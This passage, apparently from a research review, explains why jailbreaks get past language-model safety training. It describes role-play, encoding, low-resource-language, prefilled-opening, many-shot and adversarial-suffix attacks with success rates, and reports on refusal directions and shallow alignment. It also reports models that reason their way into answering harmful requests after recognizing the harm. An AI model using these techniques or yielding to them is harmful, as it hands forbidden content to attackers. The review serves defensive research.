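5. So jailbreaks are a new class of attack, and the older record says little about them.

The first premise, that earlier attacks made only small changes to an input, describes research on images better than it describes the whole field. Spammers could rewrite a message entirely, provided it still sold the product. Carlini and colleagues define an adversarial example more broadly, as any input designed to make a neural network behave incorrectly, and jailbreaks easily meet that definition. Rando and colleagues stress how different the new problems are, but they also describe the limit on pixel changes as a "toy" version of real security.

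The second premise holds for the text of a reply but is less convincing for the decision to refuse. We can treat the model as a classifier with two labels, "refuse" and "answer". A request for paper-hat instructions disguised as a scene in a play still asks for those instructions, so the correct label is still "refuse", and a model that answers has picked the wrong one. The attacker may change anything as long as the reply still contains the folding steps, just as a spammer may change anything as long as the message still sells. With the separate classifiers that companies place around their models, the comparison is literal, and getting a forbidden request past one is the same problem as in earlier adversarial attacks.

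The analogy has limits. Some newer models learn to give partial or general answers, so they are not choosing between two labels. The correct label also depends on the policy, and policies have gaps and vague boundaries that the category "cat" mostly lacks.

The third premise fits role-play well, because a prompt that asks a model to act as a character without rules works only if the model can follow the idea of a character. It fits meaningless strings badly, because they cannot persuade. If such strings can also get past a model's safety training, at least some jailbreaks resemble earlier adversarial attacks. In early 2023 it was not yet clear whether they could do this.

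### The case for continuity

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues ran two existing automated text attacks on Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot trained to avoid toxic replies. The attacks succeeded at most 8 percent of the time, compared with as much as 84 percent on GPT-2. Vicuna's training might have made it robust, or the attacks might have been too weak to expose its vulnerabilities.

The researchers tested the two attacks on problems known to have solutions. They tried huge numbers of inputs to GPT-2, found some that made it produce a particular rare token, and then set the attacks the same task. The better attack succeeded in only 11 percent of cases, or 31 percent when it could use ten times as many tokens. When an attack misses most of the solutions known to exist, its failure to break a model is poor evidence that the model is safe. Athalye and colleagues had drawn a similar lesson from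 image defences five years earlier.

The researchers then turned to models that accept pictures as well as text. Pictures allow tiny adjustments, so the standard attack on image classifiers applies directly. It produced toxic text 100 percent of the time on all four systems they tried, including one trained with human feedback. Here jailbreaks and the earlier attacks share a method, because a change δ to a picture leads to a forbidden reply. The models were small and the forbidden text was only offensive language, so the result is weak evidence of how dangerous a jailbreak can be, but it does show that safety training had not removed the old vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would work too.

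Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used automated search to find strings of text that made models comply with forbidden requests. They developed the strings on open-weight models, but the strings also worked on closed ones. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), the strings succeeded over 85 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and over 45 percent on GPT-4 and Claude-1. These figures are for models from 2023, not their successors.

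The result weakens the third premise considerably. The strings were universal and transferred between models, like the 2016 pattern on photographs and the 2019 triggers. Transfer also lets attackers target closed models, because they can develop the attack with white-box access to a model they have downloaded. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes transfer as a major vulnerability for that reason.

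Jailbreaks transfer better between some models than others. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that success on a second model depends on how strongly the jailbreak works on the first and how similarly the two models represent text internally. Training the first model to imitate the second's replies to harmless prompts also increased transfer. A developer that blocks only harmful replies may therefore still reveal information that helps an attacker.

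### Harder to solve and harder to evaluate

Even if jailbreaks are a kind of adversarial attack, they may be harder to deal with than earlier kinds. Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on classifiers. They are harder to define because there is no set limit on how much an attacker can change the input and no formal definition of "harmful". These two gaps largely explain why the problem is also harder to solve and evaluate.

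Adversarial training shows why a solution is harder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes it as the basic defence in both cases: find inputs that cause failures, train on them and repeat. For images, the developer searches for the worst change within a small, well-defined region, and the gradient is a good guide. For a language model, the corresponding problem is

min over θ of [ max over every possible x′ of P(U | x′) ]

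and nobody can search every possible text. Rando and colleagues describe the available automated searches as close to random. They also usually aim at a substitute goal, because "harmful" is not something a program can calculate. Developers therefore train mostly on attacks they already know about. Other defences filter inputs and outputs, alter the input at random or train against disturbances inside the network. None comes with a guarantee like the one in Mądry and colleagues' formula.

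Jailbreak defences are harder to evaluate for the same reasons. If a researcher reports 47 percent accuracy within a limit of 8, others can check that figure and try to reduce it. For jailbreaks, researchers commonly ask another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. The judge can be wrong, and an attacker may be able to fool it. If a developer filters outputs with a model much like the judge, the two will tend to miss the same harmful replies, and the defence will score nearly perfectly despite letting those replies through. Companies also update closed models without notice, so a second team may be testing a different system from the first.

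An image classifier must label each image correctly, while a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues argue that this does not necessarily make jailbreaks easier to prevent, because the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways. If instructions for a paper hat were forbidden, someone could still ask separately how to crease a sheet, tuck in a corner and open out a cone, then combine the three harmless answers without the model ever giving the full instructions in one place.

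Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to jailbreak, so the title of their paper's 2026 conference version, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, makes a stronger claim than its text. They distinguish average performance from worst-case performance. Astra's higher refusal rate on OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests is good evidence of improvement against those tests, but it doesn't show how well a new attack could work. Defensive distillation had also done very well against known attacks before Carlini and Wagner designed new ones that defeated it.

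### Differences of kind and of degree

Most of the differences are a matter of degree. Attacks on text, readable attacks, attacks that anyone could copy, attacks that hurt third parties and attacks on open-ended output all existed before ChatGPT, but chatbots made them much more common and much easier to carry out. The drop in the skill required is probably the most important change in practice, because it let the public try what had been a specialist's technique.

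Jailbreaks, like spam and malicious software, lack the limit on changes to the input that defines the standard image problem. Developers therefore cannot rely on the guarantees worked out for images. The lesson about testing still applies because it never depended on that limit. There is little evidence that a defence works until people who understand it have tried hard to break it.

The clearest difference is that earlier attacks made a classifier give a wrong answer, while a jailbreak makes a language model break its rules. A classifier that always gave the correct label would, by definition, have no adversarial examples. A language model that was always correct could still be jailbroken, and its forbidden answers would be more useful to the attacker. When Carlini and colleagues got a small model to advise on getting away with murder, for example, the advice was poor, which they attributed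 to the model's lack of competence.

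## Two explanations of why safety training fails

Safety training makes refusal much more likely for some inputs than for others. The best-known explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two causes. The first is competing objectives, in which a model's training to follow instructions or continue text outweighs its training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training did not cover. If these explanations are right, jailbreaks result from the way developers train models, and fixing them one at a time will not be enough.

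### How each cause works

A chatbot is trained to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. When someone asks for a bread recipe, all three kinds of training favour an answer. When someone asks for something the chatbot was trained to refuse, they conflict, and refusal normally wins. An attacker can change the outcome by adding instructions that look harmless but are hard to follow while refusing. Developers penalize chatbots for ignoring harmless instructions, so the chatbot tends to follow them. Once it has started to comply, text prediction also favours continuing, because text that begins by answering a request seldom switches to a refusal.

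Mismatched generalization requires no such conflict. Pretraining covers much of the web, including rare languages, codes and odd formats, while safety training uses a much smaller and less varied set of text. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form and answer it, because its safety training contained nothing similar.

The quantity that preference training pushes up gives a simple way to write down the difference. Call it s(x) for an input x. Rearranging its definition gives

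log [P(refusal) / P(answer)] = log [P₀(refusal) / P₀(answer)] + s(x)

where P₀ is again the probability before safety training. The first term on the right is the model's original leaning towards refusal, and s(x) is what safety training added for that input. In the paper-hat example, the original leaning was about −4.1 and s(x) was about 8. The total is 3.9, which makes a refusal nearly 50 times as likely as the folding steps.

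An attack that uses competing objectives lowers the first term. If extra instructions would have made the original model 1,000 times less inclined to refuse, the first term falls to −11 and the total to −3, so the model gives the steps about 20 times as often as it refuses. An attack that uses mismatched generalization lowers s(x) instead. If the question is in a language where safety training added only 1, the total is −3.1 and the model gives the steps almost as reliably. Wei and colleagues did not use this notation, and the figures are invented, but the example shows that the weakness an attack exploited cannot be identified from its success rate alone.

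The two explanations make different predictions about which jailbreaks will work. Competing objectives predicts that a jailbreak will work when a refusal would disobey a harmless instruction or break an established pattern. Mismatched generalization predicts that a jailbreak will work when it uses inputs that the model understands but that were rare in safety training, and that an unusual input will fail if the model cannot understand it.

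### The 2023 experiments

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas in April and May 2023 on GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, with only black-box access. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, which made the test demanding because the companies had used such examples to guide their safety training. They also had GPT-4 generate a larger set and kept the 317 requests that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. They did not look at this larger set until they had collected the data, so they could not have designed attacks to suit it.

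They compared 30 methods, some taken from a website where users shared jailbreaks and others based on the two proposed causes. They labelled each reply by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer on the right topic, or unclear, but did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. The table gives the percentage of the 32 requests that produced a harmful answer.

| Input | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
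|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Popular role-play prompt | 97 | 75 | 0 |
| Encoded request and reply | 3 | 34 | 38 |
| Best combination of methods | did not work | 94 | 84 |
| At least one method | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the larger set, the best combinations succeeded 93 percent of the time against GPT-4 and 89 percent against Claude. Both models have long since been replaced.

The plain requests were one control, confirming that the models normally refused. Other controls tested the proposed explanation more directly. One attack required the reply to begin agreeably, and it worked on GPT-4 for 22 percent of requests. When the required opening was neutral, the rate fell to 6 percent. Another attack set style rules that made a refusal hard to phrase, and it worked 25 percent of the time. Reversing the rules reduced that to zero. The content of the instructions therefore mattered,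 as the competing objectives explanation predicts, and the attacks did not work merely because the prompts were longer or stranger than usual.

Every role-play attack on Claude failed, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. The training also made Claude refuse a harmless question about a mythical creature asked in the same role-play form. It gave little protection against other methods, and for every request at least one of them worked.

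### The argument about scale

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data will not fix either cause. Their argument about competing objectives starts from the formula used to train InstructGPT, which in outline maximizes

reward − β × (departure from the earlier model) + γ × (accuracy at predicting ordinary text)

where β and γ set the importance of the last two terms. Only the reward favours refusal. The other terms keep the model fluent and useful by holding it close to what it learned before. A larger model trained with this formula faces the same trade-off. Wei and colleagues suggest that removing the conflict may require teaching human values from the start of pretraining.

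Scale may make mismatched generalization worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the encoded requests, and 91 percent of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 could read them and often answered. Safety training has to cover each new ability, and attackers can combine abilities, so the number of cases grows very quickly.

The researchers conclude that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a condition they call safety-capability parity. A simple filter cannot recognize a forbidden request written in an encoding it cannot read, and human reviewers may have the same difficulty.

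The argument is persuasive against relying on size alone, but it doesn't show that safety training cannot keep up with a model's abilities. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo differed in their safety training as well as their abilities, and the role-play prompt worked better on the weaker model. A simple filter could also stop requests in unfamiliar codes by blocking everything it cannot read, but it would block some harmless requests too and would miss harmful ones disguised in ordinary prose.

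### Role-play, languages and images

Competing objectives explain role-play attacks well. The prompt gives detailed instructions about how a character speaks, and a refusal would break character. Persuasion works similarly when a user presents a forbidden request as research or teaching, because the model has learned to help with both. *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, by Zhou, Sun and Meng, instead attributes the success of such attacks to patterns of human behaviour that models absorb from their training text. On that view, a model responds to a claim of authority partly because people do.

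Little-used languages are the standard example of mismatched generalization. According to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), translating harmful requests into such languages succeeded 79 percent of the time on GPT-4, compared with less than 15 percent for widely used languages. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) still found the weakness in *Minionese*, which tested 18 languages in four groups according to the resources available for each. There was a sharp break in safety between the second and third groups in every model tested. Their analysis suggests that the models could still refuse but that requests in the less-used languages did not trigger refusal.

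Other recent results complicate this picture. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) covers ten languages and six models. In widely used languages, the models tended to be safer on plain requests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), Lee, Maurya and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the same adversarial prompts in English and Korean. The Korean replies scored about 10 points lower on average on a 100-point harmfulness scale. When the researchers asked directly, without the jailbreak wording, the difference shrank for closed models, while open-weight models gave more harmful answers in Korean than in English.

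Together, the two causes can explain these results. Safety training covers some languages less well, so plain requests in those languages are more likely to succeed. But models also follow instructions less reliably in those languages, and elaborate jailbreaks depend on the model following instructions. Korean is widely used, however, so Lee and colleagues' results provide little evidence about the languages with the weakest protection.

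Safety training must also cover images when a model accepts them. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies both causes to such models, and Lee and colleagues mention a separate Korean test in which adding images made attacks more successful. But mismatched generalization does not explain every image attack. The finely calculated pixel changes that Carlini and colleagues used in 2023 also exploited neural networks' older weakness to small disturbances. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps Wei and colleagues' two causes and adds a third, lack of robustness, which seems to describe such attacks better, and perhaps meaningless strings too.

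### Long prompts and the power law

During 2023, the amount of text that models could accept at once grew from about a long essay to several novels. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found that this created a new weakness. They filled prompts with invented examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, then added the question they wanted answered. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. For the most serious requests, the rate of harmful replies was still rising when prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

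The increase followed a regular pattern. If n is the number of examples, then on average

−log P(harmful reply | n examples) = C × n^(−α) + K

where C, α and K are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. This is a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales if K is zero. It describes the logarithm of the probability, so the success rate itself doesn't rise in a straight line. Suppose C is 10, α is 0.5 and K is zero. One example gives a probability of about 0.005 percent, 16 examples give 8 percent, and 256 give 54 percent. An attack can therefore look harmless in a short test and become effective in a longer one. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model.

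Anil and colleagues attribute the effect to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Given several English words with their French translations, a model will usually translate the next one. Pretraining encourages this ability because much of the text on the web follows patterns that continue. After a long series of examples in which an assistant answers every request, another answer is a likely continuation. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) compares the process to temporary fine-tuning, in which the examples push the model's behaviour in the same direction as further training would.

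Two findings support this explanation. In-context learning of harmless tasks also followed power laws, and larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from examples and needed fewer of them before giving harmful replies. The second finding is stronger evidence for Wei and colleagues' argument about scale than their comparison of two GPT models, because it comes from models of different sizes within one family.

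Safety training increased C but left α almost unchanged. If it doubled C to 20 in the example above, an attacker would need 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach 54 percent. Training on the attack itself, with up to ten examples per prompt, had the same limited effect. But in one test, adding written warnings around the prompt reduced the success rate from 61 percent to 2 percent. The researchers had not yet tested how much the warnings would reduce the model's usefulness.

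### Whether the causes can be separated

The power law is hard to attribute to one cause. The repeated pattern conflicts with the training to refuse, which looks like competing objectives. But very long prompts were probably rare in safety training, which suggests mismatched generalization. Anil and colleagues found that unusual formatting seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because it was rare in safety training too. Zhou and colleagues classify the same attack under three of their four categories: unfamiliar input, learned patterns of behaviour, and attention spread too thinly across a long text.

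Many other attacks have both causes. Wei and colleagues' strongest methods deliberately combined them, and even their encoding attack did not rely on one alone. It worked on GPT-4 for 34 percent of requests when both the request and the reply were encoded, but for only 9 percent when just the request was. They concluded that the opening of a reply affects whether the model refuses. Some competing-objectives attacks also rely on this effect.

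Claude's resistance to role-play raises a more basic difficulty. Role-play is supposed to work through competing objectives, but it stopped working once safety training covered it, as mismatched generalization would predict. The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* treats jailbreaks in general as a failure of generalization, arguing that safety training teaches a model to refuse in familiar circumstances without teaching it the intended rule. In the equation above, training that covers an attack raises s(x), whatever made the attack work.

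The best evidence that competing objectives is a distinct cause comes from research on models' internal workings. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied an attack in which a small change to a prompt's layout led the model to continue a harmful text. They looked for the responsible attention heads, which are small components that carry information between tokens. Switching off some heads, which they called safety heads, made the attack succeed more often, while switching off others, which they called continuation heads, made it succeed less often.

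They then strengthened each group in Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model. The attack normally succeeded on 16 percent of one set of requests. Strengthening three safety heads reduced this to 4.4 percent, while strengthening three continuation heads raised it to 64.2 percent. Because the researchers changed the components directly, this is better evidence of a conflict than success rates from prompts. But they named the heads for their effect on the attack, so it is unclear whether the continuation heads also drive ordinary text prediction. They also studied only one kind of attack and two models, each with about 7 billion parameters.

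Two causes may also be too few to explain all jailbreaks. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) describes detectors trained to recognize successful jailbreaks from a model's internal states. When trained on nine kinds of attack and tested on a tenth, the detectors usually averaged less than 70 percent accuracy and often did worse than guessing. This result gives little support to the idea that all jailbreaks belong to two natural groups, although attacks that share a cause may still produce different internal states.

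### Whether they predict or only classify

Wei and colleagues used the two causes both to label known jailbreaks and to design new ones. The new jailbreaks beat the popular prompts of the time and worked on unseen requests. Before releasing a model, a developer could also test the prediction that an encoding becomes dangerous once the model can read it.

The account is less useful for predicting specific results, such as a role-play prompt succeeding 75 percent of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude. Predicting that would require knowing what each company's safety training covered, which companies rarely publish. The results on languages show that the account can also explain opposite outcomes after the fact. If a less-used language makes a model less safe, the result can be attributed to safety training that covered the language poorly, and if it makes a jailbreak less effective, to the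 model's poor ability to follow instructions in that language. Both explanations may be true, but to predict the outcome, researchers would have to measure coverage and ability separately before the attack.

The scheme is still useful as a checklist. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use it to compare 19 existing jailbreak detectors. They credit 18 with handling attacks based on competing objectives but only 10 with handling those based on mismatched generalization. A developer relying on one of the other nine would know to test mismatched-generalization attacks first.

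### Models that reason about a policy

Wei and colleagues studied models that learned to refuse from examples and preferences. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method teaches models to reason about a written policy. This should reduce mismatched generalization in particular, because a rule can apply to inputs that no example covered. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, who developed the method, reported that it made models more resistant to jailbreaks, reduced over-refusal and improved generalization to unfamiliar inputs.

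The improvement has limits. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model trained with this method. One technique alone succeeded 14.3 percent of the time, while a combination of three succeeded 71.4 percent of the time. They interpret this as mismatched generalization, since safety training may cover each technique but cannot cover every combination. The study is small, with 70 prompts in seven categories, and one pair of techniques did as well as all three. One of the techniques was a claim of professional authority, which fits the competing objectives explanation at least as well.

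Reasoning can even lead a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) examines models that received extra training in reasoning on harmless material such as mathematics. Before this training, they gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 percent of forbidden requests, and afterwards to between 60 and 95 percent. In many of these cases, the model used its chain of thought to talk itself into answering, and in more than 85 percent of those it had first identified the request as harmful. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which later reasoning overrides an earlier judgement that a request is unsafe.

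Despite the name, these are not jailbreaks under the four conditions, because nobody disguised the requests and the extra training had changed the models' parameters. The idea of competing objectives seems to explain them better than mismatched generalization, since the models recognized the harm and wrote out both sides of the conflict in their chain of thought. The extra training did not teach these models to reason about a safety policy, so the figures do not apply to models trained with deliberative alignment. The closest evidence for those models is Pathmanathan and Huang's finding that unsafe replies resembled the model's behaviour before safety training, which suggests that the older tendencies still compete with the policy.

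## What happens inside a model when refusal fails

A jailbreak's success rate does not show what went wrong inside the model. With white-box access, researchers can record a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, and change some of them to see whether the reply changes. A recording may show that a certain signal is weak whenever refusal fails, but the weakness could be a side effect. Changing the signal tests whether it affects refusal. Nearly all of this work uses open-weight models, mostly small ones.

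### Safety training a few tokens deep

Safety-trained models open most of their refusals with the same few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1 percent of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time, but only 2.1 percent of the time when they started its replies with a short apology. Text on the web that begins as a refusal seldom goes on to give instructions, so a pretrained model will usually finish a refusal that someone else has begun. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by changing only the first few words of its replies.

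To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared pretrained and safety-trained models one token at a time. They took a harmful request and a ready-made harmful answer, gave both models the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and measured how much their predictions for token k differed:

D(k) = sum over all tokens v of P(v) × log [P(v) / P₀(v)]

Here P(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model assigns to v as the next token, and P₀(v) is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to it. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical.

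In the paper-hat example, suppose the first token settles which kind of reply follows. The safety-trained model assigns 97 percent to a refusal, 2 percent to the folding steps and 1 percent to anything else, while the pretrained model assigns them 1, 60 and 39 percent. D(1) is then about 4.3. Next, suppose the answer so far is "First, fold the sheet in". The safety-trained model gives "half" a probability of 90 percent, and the pretrained model gives it 88 percent. If all other tokens are counted as one, the divergence is about 0.002, so the two models make nearly the same predictions once a harmful answer is under way.

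Qi and colleagues measured much higher divergence over the first few tokens than over later ones in both the Llama and Gemma models they tested. They call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

Shallow training is a problem because the chance of a full harmful answer is a product:

P(steps) = P(compliant opening) × P(remaining steps, given that opening)

If the factors are 2 percent and 97 percent, the model gives the folding steps about 2 percent of the time. An attack that raises the first factor to 70 percent without changing the second increases that rate to about 68 percent. If training had also reduced the second factor to 5 percent, the same attack would succeed only 3.5 percent of the time.

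The usual training methods do little about the second factor. People who write demonstrations do not start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the language model's own replies, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, few compliant openings remain to penalize.

Qi and colleagues tested what happens when a model is given the beginning of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1 percent of the time after five supplied tokens and 57.0 percent after 40. Since the request stayed the same, the opening must have caused the difference. This helps explain why Wei and colleagues' competing-objectives attacks worked better when they required the model to begin with an agreeable phrase. It also suggests why automated searches can find meaningless strings that work as jailbreaks, since many of these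 searches look only for a string that makes such a phrase likely.

### Training models to recover

Qi and colleagues tried to remedy this by training on the missing cases. They wrote 256 examples in which a reply starts to comply with a harmful request and then, often in mid-sentence, switches to a refusal. The harmful part was up to 100 tokens long, and they left it out in about half of the training cases. They also added ordinary requests, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep it useful. The table gives attack success rates on the 330 instructions, in percent.

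| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Forty tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Meaningless string found by automated search | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Repeated tries with different sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on a general helpfulness test fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. The training nearly eliminated the attack it imitated but only halved the success of the meaningless strings, so those strings probably exploit other weaknesses besides shallow refusal.

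The first tokens also matter when someone retrains a model. Further training on 100 harmful examples changed the model's predictions most at the start of its replies, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent within six parameter updates. Penalizing changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens during such training reduced the attack's success rate from 88.9 to 4.6 percent. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could impose this penalty, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

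Later methods affect tokens further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged form of preference training with the standard form. Its measure of how strongly training suppressed each token of a harmful answer, taken between the 20th and 100th tokens and averaged across three models, was 3.3 for standard training and 9.0 for staged training. The models trained in stages were also more resistant when an attacker wrote the start of the reply.

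### The refusal direction

Besides studying how deep into a reply safety training acts, researchers have studied where in the network a refusal comes from. As a model processes a token, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. One can picture the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a difference between two points as a direction in that space.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. They defined it as a difference of averages:

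r = average of h(x) over harmful requests − average of h(x) over harmless requests

where h(x) is the list of numbers at one chosen layer, just after the model has read request x. With lists of only two numbers, the harmful requests might average (5, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 2). The direction is then (4, 0), so only the first number distinguishes the two groups, and a new request that scores 4.8 on it looks like one the model will refuse.

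The researchers used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and found such a direction in all 13 open-weight chat models they studied. The models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Suppressing activity along the direction made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction strengthened, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

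Suppressing the direction hardly changed most models' scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics. This agrees with the earlier evidence that safety training leaves a model's knowledge in place. Accuracy fell consistently only on a test about common misconceptions. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

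These interventions show that the direction helps cause refusals, but not that jailbreak prompts work by weakening it, because a prompt changes many things inside a model at once. Arditi and colleagues examined this using one meaningless string and one model of 1.8 billion parameters. Adding the string to 128 harmful requests reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The attention heads that normally contributed most to this activity had shifted their attention from the request to the string.

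A string that would persuade no one can still draw the network's processing away from the harmful words. This is a plausible account of one attack, but the researchers say it does not fully explain even that attack. They also warn that their main result may not extend to larger or proprietary models, and that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" as much as refusal.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

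The difference of averages cannot show whether the direction represents harmfulness or refusal, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished the two by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

Researchers recorded the model's internal activity at two points: the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes a few formatting tokens that chat software adds after the request. At the first point, the activity was similar across harmful requests, whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the second, it was grouped by whether the model would refuse. The model apparently detects harm first and produces a refusal in a later step, which can fail even when the first succeeds.

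To test this causally, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Models normally answered "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Without the added question, strengthening either direction could make a model refuse, so the test separates two signals that otherwise have similar effects.

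A reader of the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may only make the words of a refusal more likely, without representing a decision to decline. They left open whether models represent such a decision at all.

They also retrained models to accept harmful requests and found that the harmfulness signal barely changed. The earlier result for 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data was similar.

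It is less clear whether jailbreak prompts leave the harmfulness signal equally intact. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks weakened the harmfulness signal in most of the models tested. But the jailbreaks that weakened it most were not the most successful, which is a reason to doubt that this weakening is the main cause of success.

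Different attacks may work in different ways. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the refusal and harmfulness signals during successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B. Role-play weakened the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal high, while requests disguised as computer code weakened both. Requests reworded by another model weakened the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active. The model complied anyway, which is hard to explain with the single-direction account.

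Chua and colleagues also measured both signals while the model was writing its reply. After role-play and rewording, the signals returned to about the strength they have in openly harmful answers. After code disguises, they returned more weakly. The model's internal state thus reflected the harm once the model had written harmful text, which was too late to change the reply.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise describes a harmfulness signal that becomes easier to read as a harmful reply gets longer. The signal was clearest when the researchers inserted the formatting marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of the reply, and much fainter in the tokens of the reply itself.

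If a model can detect harmful content without refusing, an obvious remedy is to link its internal signals for harm and refusal. Chua and colleagues trained models so that harmful content activated both signals, in the prompt and in the reply. The average success rate of four attacks fell to about a fifth of its former level on Llama-3.1-8B and on a Qwen model of similar size. They also applied the method to versions with 70 and 72 billion parameters. The training included ordinary examples of refusals as well, so the improvement cannot all be credited to linking the signals.

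### More than one direction

Other researchers have questioned whether refusal depends on a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimization instead of taking averages. In models of up to 14 billion parameters, they found whole regions of directions that control refusal. Each region has the form

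r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero

where b₁ to bₙ are directions at right angles to one another. Any mixture of them also controls refusal, provided that none has a negative weight. Geometrically, this is a cone.

Two directions at right angles might still affect each other, because later layers mix their inputs. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if intervening on one leaves the other's effect unchanged. Several refusal directions passed. A model may thus have more than one mechanism for refusing, and an attack or a detector aimed at only one could miss the rest.

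In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech, of questions too incomplete to answer and of tasks the model cannot do. The cosine similarity between directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. But strengthening any of the 11 had almost the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The style of the refusal varied, with some directions making a model cite its policy and others making it ask for more information.

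Suppressing the safety direction, by contrast, removed most safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30 to 50 percent of the incomplete or impossible requests. These results, from three small models, help interpret Arditi and colleagues' finding. One direction is enough to push a model towards or away from refusing for safety reasons, but it is not all the model uses to refuse.

Even with several mechanisms, safety behaviour can depend on a small part of a network. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko describe research in which disabling a few thousand neurons, the network's basic units, was enough to remove it. Their own method, tested on four open-weight models, gradually switches off these neurons during further safety training, so that the rest of the network has to learn to refuse. Attacks that disabled three times as many neurons then had little success, and suppressing the refusal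 direction became much less effective. Many ordinary jailbreak prompts also worked less often, although the training had included no such prompts. Because Dashtbani and Dmitrienko changed how concentrated safety behaviour was and saw robustness change with it, their result is better evidence of a cause than a correlation between refusals and certain neurons.

### One jailbreak traced through a commercial model

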